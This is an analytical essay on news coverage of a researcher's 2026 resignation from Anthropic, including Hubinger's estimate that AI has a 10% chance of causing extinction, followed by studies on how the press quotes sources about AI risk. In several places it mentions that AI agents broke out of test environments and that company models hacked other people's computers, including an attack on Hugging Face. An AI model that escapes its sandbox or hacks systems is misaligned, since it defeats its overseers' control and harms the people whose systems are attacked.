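By the time he posted, Coxon had already given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. In the interview, quoted by Queally (2026) in Common Dreams, he argued that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

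His thread on X was blunter. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. But he was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and thought American labs might well agree to slow down. He also thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

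Hubinger replied the same night. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and gave his figure. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to". In a follow-up that Queally also quoted, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones.

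Two more Anthropic researchers supported Coxon. Samuel Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

By the time PBS NewsHour opened its programme with the resignation on Wednesday, Coxon's post had more than 70 million views. He spoke to Axios that day and appeared on Bret Baier's Fox News programme. Within two days of resigning he had also talked to the television presenter Anderson Cooper, *TIME* and *WIRED*, and had his own Wikipedia article. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the views had passed 150 million by Thursday afternoon. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers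 of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That overstates the audience, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times.

Reporters got a second story in the week to 14 September, when the company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown in AI development (Lennard, 2026, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, The Intercept). NBC's *Today* opened its Monday edition with the words "Doomsday warning!", according to *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a Fox News column hostile to the coverage. ABC and NBC both led their newscasts with AI that evening (Bonilla, 2026, *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*).

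ABC led with AI again on Tuesday 15 September, because President Trump had rejected the warnings. The Fox News column quotes the anchor, David Muir, reporting that Trump thought the only guardrail AI needed was a high-IQ president, and that he was "calling it a 'hoax'". Muir's "it" is ambiguous, but according to the column's summary, Trump meant the fear of extinction. Eleven days earlier, Trump had deflected questions about AI safety and talked about beating China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

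PBS opened with AI on the Wednesday because Jacob Coxon, an unknown 27-year-old, had resigned. The following week's coverage was prompted by statements from chief executives and a president, the kind of sources Gans would have expected journalists to prefer, but Muir still needed a number and used Hubinger's.

### Three years in AI, four months at Anthropic

Critics and supporters gave very different accounts of Coxon's career, but most of their figures are compatible once his time at each employer is counted separately. Coxon wrote that he had spent the last three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for just four months, two months short of when his shares would have vested.

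TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon joined OpenAI in July 2023 and moved to Anthropic in July 2026, about two months before he resigned. Coxon's own figure of four months at Anthropic is more likely to be right, since he gave it while explaining the vesting rule and it is consistent with that rule. If TechSpot's date for his start at OpenAI is correct, he spent about two years and ten months there.

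*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), by the writer Karl Bode, correctly said that Coxon had been at Anthropic for "all of four months" but left out his much longer period at OpenAI, where he had worked on GPT-4o. Other accounts understated or overstated his experience. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained of lies about Coxon's tenure, possibly derived from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and called it absurd to describe him as entry-level. Leong's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (2026) described Coxon as "leading" pretraining at both companies, which his own posts don't claim.

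Leong's headline also misstated Coxon's job. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He helped make the models more capable and had no special role in making them safe. *TIME* considered this unusual because most of the researchers who had left with public warnings came from safety teams. In its interview, which appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he "definitely" regretted his work.

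His job put him in a good position to judge how fast models were improving and to hear what his colleagues thought about it. He told *TIME* that he had discussed his decision with many of them, and that they broadly agreed about the risks but felt the race would go on whatever they did. His evidence about OpenAI is weaker, although he had spent far longer there. He said that leaks had made people at OpenAI guarded, so it was hard to tell what its executives really believed. Pretraining research also doesn't teach anyone how governments would respond to a dangerous system, or how such a system might kill eight billion people.

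Coxon also reported no misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. The Axios headline nevertheless called him a whistleblower. Ian Krietzberg of *Puck News*, whom Forlini quotes, objected that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he had revealed no private information about their practices. Krietzberg's description is more accurate, because Coxon accused both companies of failing to act responsibly by taking part in the race at all, which they do in public.

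Forlini admired Coxon for giving up his Anthropic shares and thought this protected him from the charge of profiting from the company's coming stock sale. It does, but Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own sale. Calling for a ban on better models seems unlikely to raise the price of those shares, but a report that mentions the Anthropic shares he gave up should also mention that he kept his OpenAI shares.

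### The July letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than a thousand people in the AI industry issued a milder joint warning. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, was a single sentence asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). People kept signing, and the total was 1,200 or 1,300 in later reports. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

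News organisations covered the letter, mostly accurately. Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the tools were for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took its headline from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* described the letter as different from earlier ones because its signatories were building the technology. AFP's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare* named Amodei in its first sentence and Altman, who had not signed, in its third.

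These subjects suit a policy article, but nobody in them has done anything dramatic. The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down later, and its sentence contains no deaths, odds or culprits. Coxon named two companies that he said were endangering everyone, and he had just left one of them. Reporters could also interview him, and one interview is enough for a story about a person, as Galtung and Ruge pointed out. For the letter, reporters had more than a thousand signatories to choose from and mostly chose the most powerful, as they had with the 2023 extinction statement.

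Lichtenberg compared Coxon with earlier individuals and found a huge difference in views. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his very similar post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about a million in two days. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that anger about data centres had made the public readier to believe the industry's critics. Polls had shown opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing.

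That may explain why Coxon got more attention than Leike, or than Hinton in 2023. It does little to explain why he got more than the letter, because people already disliked data centres in July. Coxon told *WIRED* he thought it was a matter of timing, and pointed to the recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments. But the best known of these, the attack on Hugging Face, came before the letter and helped prompt it, so his explanation has the same problem.

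Over the summer, Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models, so the Hugging Face incident no longer looked like one company's accident. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki published a blog post calling for "extreme caution". Anthropic was also weeks away from going public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, which gave business reporters a reason to care about what its staff said.

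The biggest difference was probably Hubinger's reply. Axios wrote that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger had backed it, and the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote on his website that he found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation (Newport). Hubinger was much harder to dismiss as disgruntled than a former employee, because he still led the team responsible for the problem and said there was no plan. His reply had 37.2 million views when Marcus reproduced it, about six times as many as Leike's resignation.

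Luck must have contributed too. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A post can start a cascade for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happened to share it first, and a later observer may take its popularity as evidence that the claim is true. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. So the 150 million views are no reason to believe Coxon either more or less than Sharma.

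### What happened to the 10%

In two posts, Hubinger said that extinction within the next decade is more than 10% likely, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that the risk from present models is low. Readers need all three claims, because the second makes the figure more alarming and the third makes it less immediate. Reporters treated them very differently.

The BBC's report, reprinted by Nairobi Law Monthly, gave all three and put the low present risk in its second sentence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), on the San Francisco site SFist, and PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) did the same. Fortune's first report, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), mentioned the missing plan but left out the present risk.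 Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) did too. The table sorts thirteen early reports that gave the figure.

| What the report kept from Hubinger | Reports |
|---|---|
| The figure, no plan yet, and low present risk | Nairobi Law Monthly (BBC), Queally, TechSpot, Maxwell, PinkNews |
| The figure and no plan yet | Nolan, Axios (on the insiders), Axios (on the extinction debate), Lichtenberg, Chen, The Bhutanese (TIME) |
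| The figure only | The Philadelphia Inquirer, Forlini |

Eleven of the thirteen reports mentioned the lack of a plan, but only five included Hubinger's reassuring statement about present models. Someone who read only the 10% figure could reasonably have concluded that the chatbots they already used might kill them. The thirteen reports are not a random sample, so the proportions might differ in the coverage as a whole. Some reporters may have missed the statement because Hubinger put it in a separate post. But the BBC and Common Dreams had both posts, and some of the reports that left it out appeared a day later. Axios partly made up for the omission by telling readers in its own words that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat".

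TechSpot included Hubinger's claim about the plan but misreported it. It wrote that Anthropic had no plan for what to do "if it happens", meaning extinction, whereas Hubinger had said that the company had no plan for preventing it. TechSpot also seems to have attributed to Coxon Marks's remark that senior employees were more worried.

News coverage distorted the deadline more than any other detail. Coxon had said that people building AI commonly believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability for the ten years to September 2036. Both men used the word "decade", and headline writers kept combining their claims.

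Chen's headline attributed the figure to Coxon, moved the deadline to 2030 and dropped "more than", although the article correctly named Hubinger and gave the period as ten years. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, put Hubinger's deadline inside the quotation marks, so Coxon appears to have used it. Leong's headline attributed the year 2036 to Coxon. Axios opened its report on the insiders by saying that all three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", although it then quoted Hubinger's actual words. The Alaskan radio station 650 KENI changed ten years to "soon" in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026).

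ABC misidentified the speaker. According to the Fox News column, Muir attributed the figure to "a former AI researcher", a description that merges Coxon, who had left, with Hubinger, who hadn't. The error removed the most newsworthy fact about the number, that the man responsible for Anthropic's alignment research believed it while still doing the job. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) identified the speaker correctly in a headline of ordinary length. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also included the ten-year timeframe and mentioned Coxon separately, but in a very long headline.

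Chen's headline moved the deadline from 2036 to 2030, which more than doubles the implied chance of extinction by the end of 2030 if the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance over ten years is a risk of about 1.05% a year. The end of 2030 is about 4.3 years after Hubinger's post, so the chance of extinction by then would be 1 − 0.9^(4.3/10), or about 4.4%. Under the same assumption, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over ten years.

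Hubinger did not say 4.4%, and he probably wouldn't accept the assumption behind it. He thinks the danger comes from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so the risk is low now and would rise sharply if one were built. Almost all of his 10% would fall after 2030 if that happened in 2034, but most of it might fall before 2030 if it happened in 2028. He also said "more than" 10%, so every figure in the calculation is a minimum. The calculation is useful only for showing that a reporter can't apply the same percentage to a different date.

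Nolan compared the figure with a 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical respondent gave 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. She called this close to Hubinger's figure but did not say what time period the survey's answers covered.

### Criticism from left and right

The coverage annoyed people who otherwise agree on little. Their most common complaint was that Coxon had offered no evidence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and wanted proof of specific negligence so that somebody could correct it. Forlini agreed that he should have provided emails, screenshots or examples, though she thought his message had some value without them. Bode wrote that Coxon and others had given "zero evidence" that software was about to kill everyone.

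Whether this is fair depends on which of Coxon's claims needed the evidence. He said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and the natural evidence for that is their own word, which Hubinger, Marks and Benton gave within a day or so. He also claimed that this belief is true, but offered only a general argument about speed and competition. Marcus, who considers extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy, drew this distinction better than most reporters did. He thought Coxon was well placed to describe the thinking at the two companies, but that people there had much less expertise in how the world works outside their field. He added that the media too rarely separate the two.

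Forlini's other complaint, repeated in her headline, was that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do. This is a little harsh, because his thread raised pacing agreements between American labs and a temporary ban on improving models, and he told *TIME* that at minimum he wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. These proposals are vague as legislation, but an interviewer could have asked how they would work.

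Marcus also asked how extinction would happen, a question that got surprisingly little attention in a month of stories about it. He argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would not necessarily be able to kill every human, and said he had never seen the people he calls doomers address this carefully. The BBC noted that Hubinger had not explained how AI systems might attack humanity. Marcus is less convincing when he claims that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the AI companies richer. Investors have put billions into them, but the products' rapid improvement would explain that without the warnings.

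Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sold shares, PinkNews reported. Bode expected the panic to produce laws that protect the large companies from competition. Bonilla, who writes for the conservative Media Research Center's NewsBusters site, thought much the same and accused the networks of campaigning for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written in its own favour. According to Axios, people widely read Hubinger's post as either calculated fear marketing or a terrible blunder by a company about to sell shares.

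The warning can't have been both a sales pitch and a blunder, and a blunder is easier to believe. A company hoping to impress investors might want them to hear that its product is immensely powerful, but it would hardly add that it doesn't know how to control the next version. Lennard, who is very suspicious of the executives, conceded that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings. The suspicion about regulation is stronger, because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. It applies better to Altman, Amodei and Musk than to Coxon, who was no longer paid by the industry.

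Lennard's main argument was that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already does, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Time on the evening news is limited, so a segment about extinction does take time from other stories. But if Lichtenberg is right, anger about data centres helped the extinction story spread, so the two subjects didn't simply compete. The *Inquirer*'s report on the resignation also discussed electricity bills, jobs and the strain that data centres put on local resources.

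Bode made the angriest case but weakened it by misdescribing Coxon's concern. He wrote that Coxon was mainly worried that software had "gone sentient". Coxon didn't mention sentience in his thread, and a system doesn't need to be conscious to hack a company, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Bode also doubted Coxon's reliability because Coxon had praised Trump's dealmaking on Fox News and agreed with Trump that people had exaggerated the dangers of global warming. That is a fair reason to ignore Coxon on the climate, but it has no bearing on what his colleagues told him about AI.

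His criticism of the press was stronger. He showed the *New York Times* presenting the resignation as a "rebellion" that would "change everything", a prediction no reporter was in a position to make. On the right, the Fox News column objected that the networks were broadcasting "forecasts, not facts". That objection is too broad, because news programmes routinely report forecasts about things like elections and budgets. The column's own evidence suggests a narrower objection, that NBC put a question about risk to someone without the expertise to answer it. Savannah Guthrie asked Josh Tyrangiel, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, how worried viewers should be, and he answered "Extremely worried". He could describe the Hugging Face attack well, but he was no authority on the odds of an apocalypse. Bonilla thought CBS had done better that evening by letting viewers decide for themselves.

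The Daily Wire, another conservative outlet, wondered how "this random guy" had come to be everywhere. An exclusive in a national newspaper, a colleague's startling reply and his willingness to give interviews explain much of his prominence. Coxon was also labelled a "doomer". Lorenz called his thread "sanctimonious doomer posting", Marcus described him as a card-carrying doomer, and Gizmodo called him a "Doomlord". Coxon told *TIME* that the word was "kind of insane", since the chief executives had said the same things in public.

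### The effect on politics

Defenders of the coverage can point to how quickly politicians reacted. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found no comparable bipartisan response to any earlier warning.

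Some of what people credited to Coxon had already begun. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence the week before he resigned, according to Queally. In July, Representative Ted Lieu had connected the open letter with a proposed "kill switch" bill. Coxon's resignation gave Sanders an occasion to arrange a briefing for senators the following week, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, used the resignation to argue that the incentives driving AI companies were a defining political question.

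On 24 September Bode wrote that nothing had changed. Four days later the Future of Life Institute responded to a joint statement by heads of state, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and to world leaders at the United Nations who wanted to rein in the race to superintelligence. Nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation led to either. By then, governments had also heard from Pachocki and three chief executives, and had seen several companies admit that their models had hacked other people's computers.

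The claim that the story informed the public is easier to defend. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been giving similar odds for years, but Axios wrote that millions of people discovered that week that AI researchers routinely discuss the chance of human extinction. Forlini noticed this in a group chat with journalists who didn't cover technology, when an arts reporter asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". She also hoped that Coxon's example would make it easier for researchers with more specific concerns to speak, and three weeks later she interviewed Yann LeCun, who did not have such concerns.

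Coxon told *WIRED* that he might produce "independent commentary" like *AI 2027*, or work for an auditor or a transparency group if the disaster did not happen. Either job would make him easy for reporters to find when they needed a former insider.

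## How often such sources appear, and what readers take from them

The cases described so far are famous, so they are a poor guide to ordinary news about AI. Researchers study ordinary news with content analysis, coding a defined sample of articles by fixed rules and counting the results. Their counts suggest that most of the people journalists quote about AI work for technology companies and few stories mention human extinction. Experiments on readers are rarer, but they give some idea of what people take from stories about extinction.

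### Who gets quoted

*An Industry-Led Debate*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's 2018 report on British AI coverage, found that businesspeople were among the sources journalists cited most. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and national security, and left-leaning ones more about discrimination and privacy.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that industry was even more prominent in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology, and the other 33% came from government, universities, charities and elsewhere. Barakat gives no article count, so it is hard to say how precise these figures are. Some of the imbalance is natural, because a story about a new chatbot has to quote the company that made it.

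Barakat notes that the *Times* called people from technology companies AI experts without qualification, but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". It usually presented people from universities and civil society as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. A reporter can therefore make a professor seem like a sceptic by where she places the quote in the story.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) made a more careful count. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT's launch. They recorded whom each article cited and how it framed AI, meaning whether it mostly stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks.

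| Source cited | Articles, of 208 | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee or businessperson | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Researcher or engineer outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Politician or official | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Activist | 8 | 88% | 13% |

Many articles cited several kinds of source and so appear in more than one row. Tone differed most by whether the reporter had cited anyone without a stake in the product. People with a stake included university researchers describing their own systems. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 71% mostly stressed benefits. The share was 46% among articles that also cited others, and 12% among those that cited nobody with a stake.

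These figures don't prove that sources determine the tone. A story about a wrongful arrest will probably cite a politician and stress downsides because of its subject. Journalists can also supply the criticism themselves. Of the *Times* articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% still mostly stressed downsides, compared with 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*.

The former employees show that reporters were already using disaffected insiders as sources years before Jacob Coxon resigned. One was Timnit Gebru, whom Google had dismissed as co-leader of its ethical AI team. But her complaint was about how companies were using AI, not about extinction.

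### How much of the coverage is about extinction

Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Vicsek and colleagues rarely found the word "superintelligence", and the articles that used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been making his argument for years by then, in sentences just as quotable as his later ones, but three of America's leading newspapers were barely covering the subject. His personality may explain why reporters picked him in 2023, but something else must have made them want a story about extinction. ChatGPT and the warnings of company leaders are the obvious candidates.

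*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest count for the period after ChatGPT. The three researchers, from Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam, gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using the language model GPT-4o, they found 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks and sorted the harms into categories.

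| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of the six, appearing in about 1,180 articles. That is under 3% of the AI articles in the sample, even though the period included the pause letter, the extinction statement and the OpenAI crisis.

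The ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. When Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's sorting with 1,060 harms they had labelled by hand, it scored only 0.60 on a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. It put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. The researchers also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so the sample favours free outlets. It would tend to miss articles like Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky and the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Coxon.

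The choice of categories also affects the figures. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, sorted news from six countries using a different list of risks, and GPT-4o matched the human labels much better, scoring 0.90. But the list puts extinction in a broad category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which also includes chatbots that simply work badly. In the United States, 20% of the articles about harms fell into this category. Someone could therefore quote the 20% to show that the press is obsessed with AI safety, or the 7% to show the opposite.

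Within that category, right-leaning American outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about weak guardrails. In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risk more often, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. These findings are slightly at odds with the conservative critics who blamed the mainstream networks for spreading doom in September 2026, although neither sample covers television in that month.

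A theme can be important in coverage without appearing in many articles. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the *New York Times*, the Dutch paper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, all three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit concluded that journalists had presented AI's arrival as inevitable and its consequences as uncertain, rather than simply hyping it. Magalhães thinks this framing served the interests of the big technology companies. The summary gives no numbers, so it doesn't establish how often these themes appeared.

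### Employers and opinions

None of these studies can show how often the press quotes doomers. Barakat and Vicsek and colleagues recorded where people worked, and the two studies by Allaham and colleagues recorded which risks an article mentioned. Where someone works doesn't reliably show what they think about extinction.

| Person | Likely code in a count of employers | View of extinction |
|---|---|---|
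| Sam Altman, 2023 | Company | Signed the statement ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war |
| Yann LeCun, 2023 | Company | "Preposterously ridiculous" |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Company | More than 10% likely within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, after leaving Google | Former employee or academic | A serious danger |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Civil society | Very likely unless governments stop AI development |
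| Sarah Myers West, AI Now Institute | Civil society | Much of the talk is rhetoric |

The 67% in Barakat's count could include any number of people like Altman and Hubinger. Her result therefore fits both the complaint that the industry drowns out warnings about AI and the complaint that the industry's own warnings drown out everyone else.

A better count would start with a random sample of AI stories published from 2022 to 2026 by a fixed list of newspapers and broadcasters, including those behind paywalls. Coders would record everyone a story quoted on the risk of extinction, along with each person's employer, any shares they held and the label the reporter gave them. Other coders, who hadn't seen the stories, would classify each person's view from what they had published before the story appeared. These coders would need a category for people who refuse to give a probability, and would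 have to record views on extinction separately from views on loss of control.

The results could then test two claims. One is that a few people dominate the coverage, which would be true if, say, ten people supplied half of all the quotes. The other is that reporters choose sources with extreme views. If nearly all the researchers in the news either put the risk at 50% or dismissed it, the press would be leaving out the many who gave low but serious estimates in the AI Impacts surveys.

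Even this count would miss the people reporters called but didn't quote. To find them, a researcher would have to observe newsrooms, as Herbert Gans did, or at least ask reporters for their call lists.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Critics often say that extinction stories distract people from the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

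Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The last column comes from the third and largest experiment, which repeated the earlier measurements on 4,800 new people.

| Rating | Scale | First result | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
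| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The first row shows a modest effect, equivalent to about one participant in four moving up a point. Only the last row gives the critics any support. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not reappear in the third experiment. The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those tests would be expected to look significant by chance even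 if the headlines had no effect.

This is good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But extinction stories could still take news coverage away from other harms, even if they don't reduce people's concern about them. *The Intercept*'s complaint in September 2026 was mainly about what powerful people and the press discuss, which surveys of individual readers can't settle. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on public agendas, funding and regulators' attention an open question.

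The experiments also measured opinions immediately after a single reading. Nobody knows from them what a year of such headlines does.

### Real articles, slogans and a public talk

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about extinction risks, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven real news articles or videos, with 50 people per item, and asked them the same questions before and after. Readers of Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay raised their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 11 percentage points, the largest rise of the seven. Readers of another *TIME* essay, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised theirs by only about 4 points, but both groups' concern rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

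The Observatory also asked people to list three events that might cause extinction. After reading Yudkowsky, 48% of participants moved AI up the list or added it. For two Fox News items, the figure was about 30%. The Observatory suspects that trust explains the difference, since over 80% of participants trusted *TIME* to some degree and fewer than 60% trusted Fox. This may be right, but the gap is about nine people in groups of 50, and the items also differed in length, format and speaker.

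The larger problem is the lack of a control group. Someone who reads an article about AI killing everyone, and then sees the same question about extinction again, can easily guess what answer the researchers hope for. The results show that people noticed what the article said, but they are weaker evidence that it changed their minds for longer than the survey lasted.

The answers people gave before reading anything are more informative, because the Existential Risk Observatory has asked the question repeatedly. In December 2022, 7% of its American participants listed AI, robots or computers among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share was 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a 2026 survey. The Observatory warns that its method is rough and that the 34% means little by itself, but the rise is too large to be chance. It suggests that faster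 progress in AI and the heavily covered incidents of summer 2026 may have caused the latest increase, though its figures can't separate their effects.

People may believe an extinction story without wanting to do anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each question showed four messages, and respondents chose the most and the least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the paper's results it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

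Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, so they had good reason to look for the most effective message. They attribute the result partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to the lack of anything in ordinary experience comparable to an AI takeover. They tested slogans, but a news story can make extinction more concrete than a slogan can by attaching the danger to a person, as happened with Coxon's resignation.

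On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who had collected objections from colleagues. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate and six lowering it.

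Those 89 people had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their starting estimate was already ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The change in their estimates varied with experience. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas none of the ten who considered themselves experts raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion, but one would expect this pattern if newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time and experts had already taken them into account.

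### The missing experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested how the word "doomer" affects readers. The closest research concerns other messages. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), for instance, examines how hearing that scientists agree affects people, but it covers beneficial uses of AI, not its dangers.

Researchers could test the label's effect with an inexpensive experiment. They could give people the same short article about Connor Leahy, calling him an "AI doomer" in one version, an "AI safety researcher" in another, and "an entrepreneur who wants a 20-year pause" in a third. They could then ask how credible he seemed and, more usefully, what readers thought he believed. If people who read "doomer" thought he had given up hope, the experiment would confirm the confusion with climate arguments and measure it.

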